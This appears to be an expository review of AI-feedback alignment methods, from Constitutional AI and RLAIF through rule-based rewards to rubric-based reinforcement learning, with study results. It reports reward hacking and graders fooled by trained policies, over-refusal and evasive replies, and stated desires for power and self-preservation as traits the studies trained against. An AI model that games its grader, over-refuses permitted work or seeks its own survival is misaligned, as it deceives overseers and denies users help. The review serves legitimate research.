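The first large test was *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels of harmful answers. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned to dodge sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasive replies. Its training goals were also implicit in tens of thousands of comparisons, too many for anyone to read and summarize. Anthropic replaced the comparisons about harm with a "constitution" of 16 short written principles for each of two phases, plus a few worked examples.

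In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then instructed it, based on one of the principles, to point out what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite the answer to fix it. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app for it. In its critique, the model noted that this invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and in its revision it advised against the idea. The model critiqued and revised its answer four times for each prompt, each time with a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

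The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when asked to revise without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model reads both answers along with one of the principles, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The label is the probability that model assigns to each choice, for example 70 percent for one answer and 30 percent for the other. The researchers trained a single reward model on about 183,000 of these harmlessness comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. They expected that a model could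 eventually label helpfulness too, but left that for later work.

### Reasoning before judging

Bai and colleagues tested whether a model could judge such pairs, using 438 comparisons for which Anthropic's researchers had already chosen the better answer. Accuracy rose with model size, and the larger models did significantly better when they reasoned step by step before choosing. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

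Reasoning also made the labels too confident. A chain of reasoning usually ends by naming one answer, so the probability of that answer comes out close to 100 percent. When a label gives the better answer probability p, the reward model minimizes its loss by scoring that answer log(p/(1 − p)) higher than the other. The best gap is therefore 4.6 points for a label of 99 percent, but only 0.4 for a label of 60 percent. The researchers limited these labels to between 40 and 60 percent, which kept the direction of each judgement but discarded most of its strength. Without this limit, the policies learned to give more extreme answers.

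Raters then talked with the finished models and compared their replies. At any given level of helpfulness, the policies trained on model feedback were less harmful than those trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and they were almost never evasive. Labels made with step-by-step reasoning produced a slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful policy than labels made without it.

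However, the test favored the new method. The researchers told these raters to prefer, among equally harmless replies, the one that explained its objection. The raters who supplied the older human comparisons never received that instruction, and their choices probably rewarded evasive replies. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better definition of a good answer, not from better judging. A real advantage of using a constitution is that the researchers could change the definition by rewriting a few sentences instead of collecting new data.

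Policies trained for too long also showed over-optimization, scolding users or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

### How specific should the principles be?

Anthropic next tested how much detail a constitution needs. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote one set of principles against five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The second set contained only nine wordings of a single question about which answer was best for humanity.

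The reward model trained on general principles was almost as good at marking down the five traits as the one trained on specific principles. It was weakest on claims to a personal identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60 percent of the time. It was better at recognizing ordinary harmful replies than a reward model of the same size trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, even though its training had not targeted such replies. But the general principles were effective only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters. A model with 52 billion did much worse on the traits.

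One policy was trained on the general principles and on human comparisons for helpfulness. Raters found it nearly as harmless as a policy trained on Anthropic's usual constitution, and it expressed less desire for power or survival. Another policy was trained on the general principles alone, with no human comparisons in its reward model. It performed well for about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, then became evasive and steadily less helpful, as Anthropic's early assistants had when trained on human feedback.

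Kundu and colleagues see a "potentially huge problem" in relying on a general principle, because it leaves the judgment of what is good for humanity to the model, and that judgment depends on the model's pretraining text in ways that are hard to trace. More detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms.

### Human and model labels compared

Anthropic's main projects mixed human and model labels, so they did not allow a fair comparison of the two. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) varied whether people or a model made the comparisons and kept nearly everything else constant. The Google researchers used OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, which already had human labels. They had the largest model in the PaLM 2 family label the same pairs again, and built the policies and reward models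 from the smallest.

The order of the two answers affected the model's choice. When Lee's team swapped the answers, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times on 18 percent of summary pairs, and the smallest did so on 56 percent. The team therefore asked for every judgement in both orders and averaged the results.

With its best instructions, the largest model agreed with the human choice on 78 percent of summary pairs, 69 percent of helpfulness pairs and 72 percent of harmlessness pairs. The 78 percent is about as high as the agreement among OpenAI's human raters, but the comparison favors the model because Lee's team kept only the summary pairs on which the human rater was confident, and those are easier. Agreement on summaries fell to 74 percent with a mid-sized model and 63 percent with the smallest.

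Three raters then ranked the policies' outputs on each test prompt. The table gives the share of comparisons that the system named first won, before and after a statistical correction for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the supervised baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against the supervised baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
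| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Before correcting for length, the small differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. For summaries, about half of each method's advantage over the baseline disappeared at equal length, so model feedback encouraged longer summaries about as much as human feedback did. On a third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method improved meaningfully on the baseline after the length correction.

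Raters judged the harmlessness of each reply on its own. They rated 88 percent of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the baseline, and the gap remained after correcting for length. This agrees with Anthropic's result, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used human harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's early collection, which are known to favor evasive replies. Model feedback clearly beat those labels, but its lead might have been smaller over human labels collected with better instructions.

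Reward models trained on model labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74 percent against 79 on summaries, and 68 against 76 on helpfulness), but the resulting policies were equally good. One likely reason is that the test pairs came from the same collection as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on those labels could gain accuracy by learning the raters' habits. Accuracy was also a poor guide to policy quality in another comparison. Labels made with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning produced a less accurate reward model than labels made with a one-line instruction (74 percent against 78), but raters preferred the policy trained with the less accurate model 59 percent of the time.

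Lee's team read the summaries and noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age. The RLAIF policy more often wrote run-on sentences, and it ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. OpenAI's reward models had also overrated such closing questions. But in a blind comparison of 70 examples, raters found no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

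### Cheaper, but rarely better

Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost about 6 cents from a model and about 67 cents from a human. For the model, they used OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4 and assumed it would read each pair twice, once in each order. For people, they used Google Cloud's price list and an average of 304 words to read. At these prices, labeling the summarization data's roughly 92,000 comparisons would cost about $5,500 instead of $62,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the model.

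Adding model labels to human ones brought no improvement. On summaries, a policy trained on both beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, and one trained on human labels alone beat it 74 percent of the time. The difference could be due to chance. The model labeled the same dataset that people had already labeled, so its labels covered no new summaries. The researchers did not test a much larger set of model labels, though by their cost estimate they could have afforded one.

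Model feedback therefore made judging summaries and helpful dialogue much cheaper without clearly improving the results, but it did clearly improve them for harmlessness. Much of the work in judging harm is applying a policy consistently, and the human raters had received poor instructions for it. Summaries and everyday help depend more on judgements that ordinary raters could already make well.

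### Scoring outputs directly

Lee's team also removed the reward model. In direct RLAIF, a language model reads each output during reinforcement learning and rates it from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes the reward. The researchers did not use only the number the model was most likely to write. They took the probability of every possible rating and computed the average:

s(x,y) = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

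If the model gives a summary a 20 percent chance of a 6, a 50 percent chance of a 7 and a 30 percent chance of an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. A last step rescales the score to between −1 and 1. The average distinguishes between summaries that would all receive a 7 if the model had to name one number, so the policy gets a signal from small improvements.

Raters preferred the direct method's summaries to those of the supervised baseline 74 percent of the time. Ordinary RLAIF, with the same small PaLM 2 model as labeler, beat the baseline 68 percent of the time. The direct method won 60 percent of its comparisons with this version of RLAIF, or 56 percent at equal length.

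Lee and colleagues suggest that the direct method did better because training a reward model on another model's choices loses some of the information in them, and because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. It may also have helped that the small model, which was easily swayed by the order of two answers, had only one answer to read when scoring directly. The experiment did not test how far the policy could train before it exploited the scoring model, so it does not show that direct scoring avoids over-optimization.

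For helpful dialogue, the same model served as both the scorer and the starting policy, and raters still preferred the trained model's replies to the baseline's 66 percent of the time. A model can therefore pick out better answers than it usually writes, at least on tasks like these.

Direct RLAIF is a forerunner of today's rubric graders, which also score outputs during training. Its drawback is that the grader has to process every output the policy produces. In ordinary RLAIF, a large model labels a fixed set of pairs once, and a small reward model trained on those labels scores the policy's outputs.

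### A stronger teacher

The gains from model feedback also depend on how good the supervised baseline is. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted that many open projects used GPT-3.5 to write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and the stronger GPT-4 to give the feedback. The apparent benefit of reinforcement learning might then come from exposing the model to GPT-4's standards for the first time.

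To test this, the researchers fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers, then trained them further on GPT-4's preferences using DPO. For most models, the feedback raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The same happened when Claude did both. This is striking because the model that gave the feedback also judged the final answers, which should have favored training on its preferences.

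A simulated choice among 100 possible answers illustrates one explanation. The teacher's answers are typically better than about 80 percent of the possible answers, and the student's are better than about 40 percent. Imitating the teacher moves the student to good answers at once. Feedback on the student's own attempts can only reinforce the best of what it already produces, and few of those attempts are as good as the teacher's. If the student sometimes wrote answers better than the teacher's, feedback could improve it more than imitation.

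The criticism applies only partly to the Google study. The direct method worked on helpful dialogue without any stronger model, so a better teacher cannot explain that gain. For summaries, though, the baseline had learned to imitate ones written by Reddit users. Training a small model to imitate summaries by the largest PaLM 2 model might have closed much of the gap, but the study did not test this. The comparison matters less for a company training the best existing model, because it has no stronger model to imitate.

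Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their finding to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so human comparisons can teach a model things that human demonstrations leave out. A language model, however, can need more computation to read and compare two long answers than to write one good one.

### Rules as part of the reward

OpenAI used model feedback on a narrower problem, deciding when and how to refuse a request. Human comparisons had caused trouble there. For example, when users mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) split the refusal policy into short true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".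 A language model did the grading, and the researchers needed only 518 labeled replies to refine its instructions, whereas Sparrow's rule model had learned from more than 14,000 conversations labeled by people.

For each reply y to a prompt x, the grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The reward is

R(x,y) = r(x,y) + w₁φ₁(x,y) + w₂φ₂(x,y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x,y)

where r is an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write replies of known quality, from a perfect refusal to a reply with forbidden content, and looked for weights that put each better reply at least one point above each worse one. Suppose r gives a polite refusal 0.5 and dangerous instructions 2.0. A weight of 1 on "refuses" and −2 on "contains disallowed content" changes the totals to 1.5 and 0, which is the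 right order with room to spare. With only about 20 weights, the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

OpenAI compared three policies trained with different rewards. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which policy had written each one. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, which is low if either one is low.

| Reward | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Combined score |
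|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human safety comparisons refused far too often. Its first version refused every safe request in the test because raters preferred a helpful answer to a refusal in too few of the comparisons. The researchers had to add such examples by hand before they could use the policy as a baseline. A rule-based grader penalizes an unnecessary refusal whenever the policy produces one.

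The lead over the helpfulness-only policy is small in this table and could be due to chance. The rules made a much bigger difference on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. By the researchers' automatic check, 69 percent of the helpfulness-only policy's replies were acceptable, compared with 96 percent for the policy trained with rules and nearly 100 percent for the one trained with human comparisons. That check used the same kind of grader as the training, but two other automatic tools ranked the policies in the same order.

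The method depends heavily on the grader. Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes, which averaged 44, 68, 75 and 94 percent accuracy on the yes-or-no statements, from smallest to largest. Larger graders also led to fewer unnecessary refusals in the trained policy.

### Teaching the rules to the policy

In rule-based rewards, the grader is given the rules but the model being trained is not. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of the rules. Developers first give a reasoning model a prompt and a safety policy, then record its answer and its reasoning, which refers to the policy. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules. Finally, they use reinforcement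 learning to improve its reasoning, with scores from the same reward model. No person labels the reasoning or the answers.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model on the text of its safety rules. OpenAI contrasts this with RLHF and Constitutional AI, where the written standards only shape the training labels and the model has to infer the rules from examples. In one case, a user asks for an untraceable way to pay and hides the request in a simple letter code. The model decodes it, cites the rule against helping people evade the police in its reasoning, and refuses.

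OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, with deliberative alignment, and reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. This comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect, because o1 could also reason at length before answering, unlike the other models.

Written rules work well for refusals because the desired behavior is easy to state and check. Mu and colleagues expected more difficulty with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. They proposed using rules for clear requirements such as avoiding slang, and a reward model trained on human comparisons for qualities such as coherence. Developers still combine the two. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a policy to refuse less often by averaging two scores. One comes from a learned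 reward model that favors helpful answers, and the other from GPT-5-mini, which judges only whether a reply is a refusal and how severe it is.

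## How do rubric rewards differ from early human feedback?

OpenAI's rule-based rewards applied one short set of statements to refusals. Rubric rewards extend this idea to open-ended work by giving each prompt its own list of criteria. For example, a question about a patient gets criteria specific to that patient.

### From criteria to a score

Experts, language models or both can write the criteria. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Expert-written criteria are expensive, so most training projects have a language model write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues gave the model a reference answer to work from. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues showed a model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and had it write criteria that explain the difference. They kept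 a rubric only if a model using it picked the preferred answer.

During training, a grader reads each output and marks every criterion as met or unmet. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j(x,y) is 1 when output y meets that criterion for prompt x and 0 when it does not, the reward is

r(x,y) = Σ w_j c_j(x,y) / Σ w_j

Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

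In one question from Gunjal's medical data, the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The table lists four of the question's seven criteria and two invented answers. Answer A correctly calculates the full correction, 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends giving all of it and includes no warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq, explains why and warns of the risks, but skips the formula.

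| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full correction | 5 | met | unmet |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | unmet | met |
| Explains why doctors give only part of the correction at first | 4 | unmet | met |
| Fails to mention the risks of correcting too fast | −1 | met | unmet |

Because one weight is negative, the four weights add up to 13 while a perfect answer earns 14 points, so dividing by their sum would give that answer a score above 1. HealthBench avoids this by dividing by the sum of the positive weights only. Answer A then scores (5 − 1)/14, or 0.29, and answer B scores 9/14, or 0.64. An answer that meets none of the positive criteria and gives no warning scores −0.07. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench's criteria carry between −10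 and 10 points and that a single conversation can score below zero.

Another option is to reverse the negative criterion so that it gives credit for avoiding the fault, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Answer A then scores 5/15 and answer B 10/15. Gunjal and colleagues also word their pitfalls positively, but they replace the numbers with a fixed weight for each label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The warning about risk then carries a quarter of the total weight instead of a fifteenth. Answer B rises to 0.72, while answer A still gets 0.28, even though the dose it recommends is five times too high according to the reference answer. These choices, which the grader doesn't make, affect what the policy learns.

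### Criteria against a plain rating

Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded the outputs. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several outputs for each prompt, here 16, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

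The researchers compared two ways of using a rubric. In one, the grader marked each criterion separately and the formula combined the marks. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating produced the best policies. Compared with a policy trained on ratings without criteria, the best rubric policy scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is cleaner evidence that the policy improved, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, while HealthBench uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test.

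A smaller experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts helps to separate the causes:

| What the policy learned from | Score on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without criteria | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
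| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer to the plain rating raised the score by 7.8 points, and adding a rubric instead raised it by 8.1. Adding both raised it by 12, less than the sum of the two gains, so rubrics and reference answers seem to supply some of the same information. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human preferences.

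### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues made that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). They had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations. The same model then scored two answers to each instruction on every item from 0 to 100, 25 times, and they averaged the scores. If a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, they included its result in the average. They kept the 40 percent of pairs with the widest gap on some item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO.

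The other policies in the table learned from the same instructions, but a different judge chose the better answer. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models with 27 and 8 billion parameters. The plain judge is the 72B model, prompted with nearly the same instructions but no checklist.

| Judge | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
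| Plain judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether an answer satisfies explicit constraints, and checklists did better on all three. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests. Skywork did better on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, though its lead shrank after a correction for length. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Checklists were better at getting the policy to do everything the user had listed, but a good reward model was at least as useful when the user had listed little. The experiment also measured only how well each judge labels a fixed set of answers, not what happens when a policy trains against a checklist for a long time.

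### Six differences

Rubric training changes several things at once, and each could ease a different limit of the earlier work.

| | Early human feedback | Rubric rewards | Limit it should ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One overall choice | Written criteria | Length and tone sway raters |
| Source of the standard | Raters with minutes per judgement | Experts, or models with expert answers | Raters cannot check specialist work |
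| Scoring | One learned number | Verdicts after reasoning, with a reference answer | Convincing wrong answers win |
| Grader | Small model fitted to comparisons | Large general model with instructions | Scores fail on unfamiliar outputs |
| Policy | Answers at once | Reasons first | Few gains in skill |
| Training | About 8 outputs per prompt in all | 8 to 32 outputs each time a prompt comes up | Short runs |

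#### Explicit criteria

A grader that must decide whether an answer names the right dose has less room than a rater to be swayed by an overall impression. The best evidence is the comparison between the checklist judge and the plain judge, because the same 72B model served as both. Without a checklist, it gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the fragments 0.

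How the criteria are combined into a score seems to matter less than what they say. Gunjal's best policy was trained on a single overall rating of each response, and removing the importance labels from the rubrics did not lower the HealthBench score (38.8 percent without them, 37.2 percent with them). Removing the pitfalls also made no difference. But a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Sparrow also used the same rules for every conversation, although its rules covered conduct, where general rules make more sense.

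Explicit criteria miss qualities that nobody thought to list. Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval may partly reflect this, though the benchmark's judge model may simply favor the same kinds of responses as Skywork.

#### Expert authors

A physician can spend an hour writing a rubric for one question, and a grader can then apply it to every answer the policy produces for that question. A project therefore pays for expert time once per question instead of once per comparison.

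In Gunjal's experiment, however, physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, probably because the reference answers already contained the expertise. When six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the policies trained with those rubrics scored between 31.1 and 34.2 percent. Qwen's 7B model wrote rubrics almost as useful as those from its 72B model. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised the resulting policy's score from 32.4 to 35.9 percent, a larger change than switching between any two of the six models produced.

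Experts also have to anticipate how a policy will go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that their pitfall criteria had no effect because models are poor at predicting common failures. Viswanathan and colleagues had some success by collecting answers from four small models first, then having the 72B model write a checklist of every way an answer could fail. Policies trained on these checklists satisfied 75.3 percent of FollowBench's constraint sets, compared with 72.8 percent for checklists drawn from the instruction alone.

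#### A grader that reasons

Unlike the hurried raters in Wen's experiment, a grader can read a whole passage, work through the problem and compare the result with a reference answer. Gunjal's plain rating shows how much the reference answer helps on its own.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning in graders. As in Gao's over-optimization experiments, a model stood in for the raters. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to match its scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8-billion-parameter grader that reasoned for about 43 tokens reached 80, and one that reasoned for about 980 tokens reached 89.

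Graders that scored without reasoning first all led to over-optimization, and larger ones only delayed it. Policies trained against the graders that reasoned longest kept improving according to the stand-in's scores, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to fool the stand-in too. When the stand-in wrote a rubric for each prompt, a 14B grader that scored without reasoning agreed with the stand-in more closely, but policies trained against that grader still over-optimized.

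The best-known rubric results don't depend on the advantage of a reasoning grader, since Gunjal's grader, GPT-4o-mini, is not a reasoning model. A reasoning grader also takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run theirs as to train the policy.

#### A grader that needs no fitting

A large general model is trained on far more kinds of text than a small reward model fitted to comparisons, so it should score unfamiliar outputs more reliably. Direct RLAIF had already used such a model to score outputs, with a rating from 1 to 10 instead of a rubric.

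*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this. Adding 5,000 answers from stronger models to a fitted reward model's training data did not help it guide the policy, apparently because it learned superficial features of those answers. Rubrics could use such answers, because a criterion about a diagnosis does not depend on which model wrote the answer. The researchers note that other projects have fitted good reward models to stronger models' answers, but with up to 20 million of them.

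*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, using a 32B policy. When the policy was trained against a modern fitted reward model, its answers quickly grew too long for the benchmark, and its score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. With a length penalty, it scored 71.4. Rubric training on the same kind of prompts, before any rewriting, reached 68.6 without a length penalty, so it avoided the collapse but did not improve on the starting model's 71.0.

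Size also matters for a grader that has not been trained to grade. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen3 model, prompted to reason and judge, improved the policy very little. In *OpenRubrics*, an 8B model prompted to write and apply a rubric chose the better of two answers 57.7 percent of the time, averaged over several benchmarks, and 70.1 percent after fine-tuning on the project's rubrics. Without such training, a grader's biases also go uncorrected, whereas Anthropic could retrain its reward model every week on fresh comparisons.

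#### A policy that reasons

A policy that plans before it writes might gain more from the same reward than the early policies, which answered immediately. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained policies to reason at length before answering ordinary requests and scored only the answers. These policies outscored standard RLHF by 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks and by 1 to 3 points on other tasks, such as creative writing and general knowledge.

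The gain does not depend on rubrics, since the reward came from an ordinary preference-based reward model. So when a rubric-trained reasoning model does better than the assistants of 2022, some of the improvement may come from the reasoning. This also makes the earlier record a weaker guide to what human feedback can do, because RLHF before 2024 was rarely used to train reasoning models.

The grader usually sees only the answer, so the reward does not directly check the reasoning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that when developers added a bonus for shorter reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the grader's score kept improving. The policy did not need to reason to score well on those tasks.

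#### More training

Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 updates on batches of 1,024, or more than a million outputs in all, nearly five times as many as InstructGPT's policy generated.

R1-Zero is the main reason to expect long training to help, but it was trained with an exact check of the answer, not a judge whose mistakes it could exploit. Most published rubric experiments are also small by comparison. *Chasing the Tail* used 5,000 training prompts per dataset, and *QUBRIC* used 8,000 for instruction following.

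### Errors among the best answers

A rubric score is still a proxy, and *Chasing the Tail* shows that its errors do the most damage among the best answers. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the top tenth makes up 63 percent of the ideal policy's outputs, and the lower half makes up less than 1 percent. Misranking bad answers therefore does little harm, but confusing good answers with excellent ones affects most of what the policy writes.

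When GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the prompt alone, their scores matched a strong judge's choice on 66.2 percent of pairs of answers from a weak model, but only 40.3 percent of pairs from a better one. Ties counted as errors, and two good answers can easily tie by meeting every criterion. Early reward models had a milder drop in accuracy, with Anthropic's less accurate on replies from its newer policies. Policies trained on the GPT-4.1 rubrics did no better on HealthBench than a supervised baseline.

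The researchers improved the rubrics by collecting answers from several strong models, taking the two that scored highest and having GPT-4.1 write a criterion to separate them. In one medical example, two answers tied until the model added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them had mentioned. After repeated rounds, the rubrics matched the judge on 47.9 percent of the strong pairs and tied or chose wrongly on the rest. With the improved rubrics, the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B on medical prompts was 34.4 percent, up from 21.7 percent, and it started to decline after about 160 training steps instead of 60.

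### Knowing what a good answer contains

A rubric can only be as precise as the prompt allows. A request such as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any list to cover, so the rubric writer falls back on criteria such as "the explanation is accurate". *QUBRIC* tried to fix this by narrowing the prompts, which went badly at first. One user had asked what level of testosterone is safe for men. A model rewrote this as a question about the exact upper limit in a named 2018 guideline, and the criteria then tested whether the answer cited that document. All four sample answers failed all six criteria. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of outputs, so it learns nothing from a prompt on which every output gets the same score.

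The researchers then extracted key points from several strong models' answers and built each new question around one or two of those points. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor reviews a powerlifter's unusually high test result. Ten of the new question's 13 criteria distinguished between the sample answers. Rubric training on the rewritten prompts raised the policy's score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 71.0 to 76.5.

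The improvement came partly from the new questions, each of which had a definite core answer that the criteria could state instead of leaving it to the grader. The researchers contrast a criterion that an answer must attribute ice's expansion to hydrogen bonding with one that only requires a scientifically accurate explanation. Graders agreed more on the first kind (0.72 compared with 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although the sample contained only 59 criteria of the second kind. Replacing the 235B grader with a 32B one hardly changed the trained policy.

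The grader still makes mistakes, and they are systematic. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, five models agreed with the human verdict 75 to 86 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 answers and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 13. Averaging more verdicts from the same grader would not remove this kind of bias.

Writing knowledge into the criteria moves the hard judgement from the rater to whoever supplies the key points. A physician or a strong model can supply them for a question about hormone levels, but it is less clear who could for a poem or an unsolved research problem.

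## Do rubric-trained models run into the same limits?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that rubric training runs into most of the limits that stopped early training on human feedback, although a good grader delays and reduces the damage. Nearly all of these experiments trained open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems, which are much larger.

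### Over-optimization with a weak grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, is the most direct test of over-optimization. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts, and each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b, keeping the other settings identical. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics, for evaluation only. The panel had the same role as the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

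Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel judges rejected. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39 percent.

| | Weak grader, medicine | Weak grader, science | Strong grader, medicine | Strong grader, science |
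|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21% | 19–28% |

On the starting model's answers, the weak grader wrongly passed only one medical criterion in ten. By the end of training, the panel rejected nearly two thirds of the medical credits the policy had just gained. This second rate somewhat overstates the problem, because a grader that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will produce some new credits even if the answers haven't changed, and these make up more of the total once real improvement slows.

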